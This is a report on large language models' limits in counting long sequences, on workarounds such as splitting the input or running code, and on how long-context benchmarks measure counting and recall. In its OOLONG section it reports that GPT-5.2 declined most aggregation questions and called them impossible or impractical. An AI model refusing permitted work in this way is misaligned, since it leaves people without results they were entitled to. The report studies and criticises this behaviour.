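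This is evidence that commas counteract representational collapse, but the researchers measured the vectors, not the accuracy of the copies. Ordinary commas also don't mark which group the model has reached, because the groups look alike. Dai and Fan's standard sequences already have a comma after every letter, and the median model still loses count at 50. Numbered separators would be much more informative. If each row of ten letters began with a label such as "line 12", the model could find the last label and would have to count only the last row.

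Another approach is to split the input into parts that the model can count reliably. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had models count each part separately, write down the partial counts and add them up. They report high accuracy on counts too large for the models to handle in one go. Their experiments suggest that the model stores each part's count at that part's last item, and that attention heads then carry it to the place where the model writes it down.

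Hasani and colleagues attribute the original limit to the number of layers, but splitting the row could work whatever the cause, as long as each part stays below the limit. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, starts to miscount at about 28 letters, so a row of 500 would need at least 18 parts. With 20 parts of 25 letters and an assumed accuracy of 99% per part, the chance of counting every part correctly would be 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

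However, a model that splits a row of identical letters itself can lose its place. In 95 of the wrong answers in Dai and Fan's study, the model got the size of the last group wrong. If a program instead splits the row after every 25 letters, it has already done the counting. Splitting is more useful when the text has natural divisions, such as the pages of a report or the days in a log, and the number of items in each is unknown.

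*Counting on Thinking* (2026) examines conversations in which each turn adds a letter, and notes that a single counter updated once per turn gives the exact total. The model can write the new count after every turn, so it never has to keep track of its position in a long sequence.

### Running code

A program can easily count letters in a sequence of any length, because it goes through the text in order and keeps the count in memory. If a Python program holds the sequence in a variable called `text`, `text.count("a")` returns the exact number of a's. Dai and Fan switched off all tools for their survey, so the capacities they report don't measure how well a model can count when it can run code. The model needs a tool that runs the code, since models without one sometimes make up the output.

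The sequence must also reach the program intact. A model that writes the sequence into its code has to copy it, and Barbero and colleagues warned in 2024 that poor copying could undermine the use of tools. Copying identical items becomes unreliable after a few hundred. If the prompt contains 600 letters and the model leaves out 100, the program returns 500. Because the program counted its input correctly, it gives no error message to alert the user.

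Dai and Fan note that the model can avoid copying the input by passing the tool a reference to where it is stored. If the sequence is in a file, the model can write `open("letters.txt").read().count("a")`, which is the same length for ten letters or ten million. The file should contain only the sequence, because the question in Dai and Fan's prompt also contains three a's, and running this code on the whole prompt would overcount by three.

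Code can select the items to count only if a simple rule identifies them. A text search would find all the city records in Shan and colleagues' essays, because they share the same wording. To count a product's negative reviews, a program could pass the reviews to the model one at a time and keep the tally, but the model would have to judge each one. If the model misjudged 2% of 100 reviews, the program would count about two reviews wrongly.

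## How long-context evaluations test counting and recall

A long-context evaluation gives a model a task with a long input and measures how its performance changes as the input grows. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the input the answer depends on. This ranges from a single sentence in retrieval tests to nearly every line in aggregation tests.

### Finding one fact

In the original test, Needle in a Haystack, researchers hide one sentence in a long unrelated text, often essays by Paul Graham, and ask the model about it. The score is the share of right answers at each text length and position of the hidden sentence. Song, Zheng and Luo (2024) noted in *Counting-Stars* that many new models already scored nearly perfectly, so the test no longer told them apart.

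Chroma made the needle-in-a-haystack test harder in 2025. One question asked about "the best writing advice I got from my college classmate", and the needle, the sentence containing the answer, used almost the same words. Other needles were less similar to the question. Models could still answer with these needles in short texts, but as the texts grew, their accuracy fell faster than with the more similar needles. Accuracy also fell when the text contained a distractor, such as a sentence about advice from a college professor, and fell further with four distractors. The needle's position made no notable difference.

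Among 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash made no errors in Dai and Fan's table lookups, a simple version of this test.

### Telling similar passages apart

In multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), the model reads a long conversation in which the user makes several similar requests, for example for poems about the same topic, and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the second. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa et al., 2025) describes this as a test of basic counting. OpenAI's versions have two, four or eight such requests, so the model never has to count past eight. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the required reply, so a nearly exact copy earns most of the credit.

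The table shows scores in percent on the eight-request version, MRCR v2. The scores for the two newest models come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The others come from a table that the software vendor CodingFleet credits to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement. The last column shows counting capacity from Dai and Fan's survey, with reasoning turned on for models that make it optional.

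| Model | 128K–256K tokens | 256K–512K | 512K–1M | Counting capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0 | 96.3 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5 | 73.8 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | – | 32.2 | 156 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | – | 26.3 | 518 |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the retrieval score in the longest conversations doubled, while counting capacity fell by almost half. Gemini 3.1 Pro has by far the highest counting capacity but the lowest retrieval score in those conversations. Five models are too few to show that improving one skill weakens the other, but better retrieval did not bring better counting.

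The longest length tested also limits what an evaluation can show. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2's curve stopped at 256,000 tokens, and that the decline beyond that length became visible only with GPT-5.4, whose curve extended to a million tokens.

For Counting-Stars, Song and colleagues inserted 32 sentences such as "The little penguin counted 15 ★" into essays at equal intervals and asked the model to list all the numbers. Despite the test's name, the model doesn't have to count or add anything. Its score is the share of the numbers it finds. In a harder version, each sentence also gives a wrong number, one higher or lower than the right one, which the penguin then corrects.

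The original scores, from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. On the English texts, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 83% of the numbers in the basic version and 37% in the harder one. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo found 72% and 65%. The ranking changed in the harder version, where models had to tell apart two numbers in the same sentence. The more recent test by Shan and colleagues also scatters records through essays, but models must report the total number of records.

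### Following links and comparing frequencies

In GraphWalks, the input is a list of links between nodes, and the model has to search outward from a given node. For example, if the links are A3 → 7F, A3 → C1, 7F → 09, C1 → E4 and E4 → 09, the nodes two steps from A3 are 09 and E4. The real test uses longer random codes and far more links.

The usual score, F1, combines precision (the share of listed nodes that are right) with recall (the share of right nodes that the model lists):

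$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A reply that lists only 09 has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½, so it scores about 0.67.

The GPT-6 Astra announcement includes no GraphWalks score, since its only long-context test is MRCR. The recent experiment most similar to GraphWalks is Dai and Fan's chain of references, in which Claude Sonnet 5 reached 299 links. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash showed no collapse up to 320 links, the longest chain tested. A chain is easier than GraphWalks because each word points to only one other, so the model doesn't have to track several branches.

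RULER, a collection of synthetic tests from 2024, includes tasks in which the model must find the most common words in a long list of random nouns. In "lamp river lamp chair lamp river", the most common word is "lamp". The score is the share of the expected words that appear in the reply.

Every word in the list affects the frequencies, but the model doesn't need an exact count. If the common words appear 30 times and the others three times, the model can miss several copies and still name the right words. The task also suits attention, because attention takes an average over the text, and an average preserves each word's share. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can gather information from a whole text, but not that it can produce an exact total.

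### Combining many entries

OOLONG is closer to practical work such as summarizing customer feedback. In its synthetic half, the input is many short texts, such as text messages, each with a user and a date. To count the spam messages, for example, the model has to classify each message and add up the results. Harder questions cover only certain users or compare the periods before and after a date.

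The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Questions include how many minor spells the players cast and which type of dice roll was most common. The right answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand.

Bertsch and colleagues accept only exact answers for labels, dates and users, but give partial credit for numbers. If the right number is $y$ and the model answers $\hat y$, the score is

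$$0.75^{|y-\hat y|}$$

An answer off by one scores 0.75, and an answer off by ten scores 0.06. A model that was always off by one would therefore score 75% with no correct answers.

Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. To test whether the models mislabeled individual text entries, Bertsch and colleagues added the correct label to each one. This raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points, so most of the difficulty was in selecting and combining the entries.

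When GPT-5 used a search tool to find the relevant parts and could run code, it scored 16 to 18 points lower on one or two episodes of the show than when it read the full transcripts.

### Good retrieval without good aggregation

GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR but worse than GPT-5 on OOLONG's synthetic tasks. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and answered 44.5% of those correctly, or about 37% of all questions. GPT-5.2 answered 52.8% of the questions it attempted correctly, but it attempted only 32%, so it got about 17% of all questions right. When it didn't attempt a question, it typically described the task as impossible or impractical.

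GPT-5.2's lower overall score therefore reflects its refusals more than its accuracy. Its higher accuracy on the questions it attempted doesn't show that it aggregates better than GPT-5, because it may have attempted mainly easier ones. But for someone who needs a total from a long document, a refusal is as unhelpful as a failed calculation, and GPT-5.2's MRCR results did not indicate that it would refuse.

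These models date from late 2025. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives no aggregation score, and the model's near-perfect MRCR results don't show how well it can combine information from a whole text.

In Dai and Fan's tests of 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash made no errors in the table lookups. With reasoning on, they began to miscount rows of letters at 89, 115 and 352 letters, respectively, although those rows contain far fewer tokens than a table of 1,000 entries. Accurate retrieval therefore does not guarantee accurate counting, even at shorter lengths.

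### Designing a reliable counting test

A longer input often makes the task itself harder. Chroma notes this problem in GraphWalks, where a longer input means a larger graph to search. Rows of identical letters have the same problem, because each added letter also raises the count. Researchers can separate the effect of input length from that of task difficulty by keeping the number of letters fixed and adding other text, or by varying the number of targets and the total length independently.

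Dai and Fan placed 5,000 to 20,000 tokens of neutral text before rows of letters. They tested one Claude Opus model this way, through a reseller, and the added text changed none of its replies, including the first wrong one. This model's replies depended on the number of items rather than the length of the prompt.

The kind of added text can also affect accuracy. In Latent List, another test that Chroma describes, a model works out the result of a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Adding operations that cancel each other out lowers accuracy more than adding print statements, even though neither changes the answer.

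Retrieval can be too easy when the question and the needle share words. NoLiMa, a variant of the needle test, avoids this overlap. For example, it asks "Which character has been to Helsinki?" when the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. About 72% of NoLiMa's questions need such outside knowledge, and a wrong answer to one of them may simply mean that the model lacks it.

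Counting identical letters requires no outside knowledge, and finding one matching letter doesn't reveal the total. When a list mixes targets with items to ignore, both should have the same form so that the model cannot pick out the targets by style. Repeating the test with the targets labeled can then show how many errors come from failing to recognize them.

The same number of tokens can represent different amounts of text for different models. Song and colleagues measured length in GPT-4 Turbo tokens, while Bertsch and colleagues used Llama 2's tokenizer. A counting test should therefore report the number of items as well as tokens. Dai and Fan checked how every tokenizer in their study split the rows.

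The required answer format can also distort a score. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting in prose although the prompt asked for a single integer. With a limit of 128 output tokens, its replies often ended before the answer, and its capacity appeared to be 39 to 65, compared with 320 to 424 when the limit was 8,192 tokens.

Two other models returned a server error whenever the instructions required an integer alone. The error had a code that normally indicates success, so a program that checked only the code would have recorded an empty answer. Researchers can catch such problems by saving the full replies and recording wrong, missing and refused answers separately.

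Control questions help show why a model fails. In Dai and Fan's object-tracking task, models at and beyond their limits correctly answered 89% of questions about the last swap, and 96% of questions when the prompt stated the objects' current locations. When models beyond their limits had to work out the location themselves, they were correct only 20% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They could read the text and answer in the right format, but they could not keep track of the objects. In a counting test, a researcher could similarly ask the model to repeat a number given in the prompt.

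Reasoning settings and output limits also need to be the same at every length. On OOLONG's synthetic tasks, at a context length of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of tokens before answering 45% of the questions, so its score there could not exceed 55%. At 512,000 tokens, it ran out on only 11.8% of questions, and its score rose slightly. Bertsch and colleagues don't know why it ran out less often.

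OpenAI reports each model's best score at any reasoning setting. This shows what a model can do under favorable conditions, but not how it performs when it answers immediately. A counting test should switch off tools, run each model with reasoning on and off, and check the token counts to confirm that the settings worked. Dai and Fan also kept the output limit fixed after failures, since raising it would have given the model more tokens at the hardest lengths.

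Counting-Stars uses only one text at each length, so chance can produce a dip or a recovery in its scores. OOLONG's synthetic half has 400 questions per length, but 25 questions share each input, so there are only 16 different inputs per length. A single difficult input can affect up to 25 answers.

If a model is right half the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about nine percentage points even after 30 independent trials. An estimate fitted to results from a series of lengths is less sensitive to chance. When Dai and Fan kept every fifth question, their capacity estimate typically fell by just two items.

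A pass mark can make small differences in score look like a limit. According to CodingFleet's table, GPT-5.5 scored 90.0% on MRCR at 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, then 83.1%, 87.5% and 81.5% as the length doubled each time. With a pass mark of 85%, the model would pass, fail, pass and fail, although its scores differ by less than nine points.

All-or-nothing scoring can also make a gradual decline look sudden. If a model's chance of finding each of 32 numbers fell from 99% to 95%, its average score would fall by four percentage points, but its chance of finding all 32 would fall from 72% to 19%, assuming independent errors. Exact scoring is appropriate for counting, but the accuracy at each length and the size of the errors show whether the model really changes suddenly.

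### What a counting score says about other work

Dai and Fan compared models' counting capacity with their scores on 66 public benchmarks and on the researchers' own object-tracking task. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They adjusted for general capability using an index from the research organization Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks.

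| Compared with counting capacity | Correlation | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Balrog (playing games) | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Object tracking, reasoning off | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 0.31 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 0.24 | – |

Counting capacity is a poor guide to coding skill or knowledge. Its correlation with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was higher at 0.60, but general capability explains that link. General capability also largely explains the correlations with Balrog and WeirdML, which shrink after adjustment for it.

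The link with METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, is harder to dismiss. Screening many benchmarks is likely to produce some strong correlations by chance, but this one remained statistically significant after a correction for the number screened. However, it is based on only 24 models, and the 95% interval for the adjusted correlation is 0.39 to 0.87. Without Anthropic's six models, the estimate is 0.65.

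It is less clear that counting capacity helps predict the time horizon. Dai and Fan fitted a predictor to the models from all companies but one, then tested it on the models from the company left out. The general index alone explained 81% of the variation in time horizons, and adding counting capacity raised this to 90%. But when they repeatedly resampled the models, the interval for this gain included zero.

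Time horizons can also grow without any improvement in counting. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes, while counting capacity stayed around 600. Capacity dropped sharply in later Opus models, but they were not on METR's leaderboard, so it could not be used to check whether the drop affected their time horizons.

With reasoning off, object-tracking capacity and counting capacity were positively correlated across 22 models, even after adjusting for general capability. But the correlation fell to 0.31 without Anthropic's five models, and to 0.24 when Dai and Fan compared each model with its company's average. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between companies, such as their training methods, rather than a common ability that varies from model to model.

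Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. AI agents usually keep written notes, so it is unclear why a limit on counting without landmarks should affect them. Dai and Fan suggest that an agent may have to reread its notes and combine them in a single pass at each step, so the same internal limit would determine how many notes it can use. They propose testing this by varying the length of the notes.
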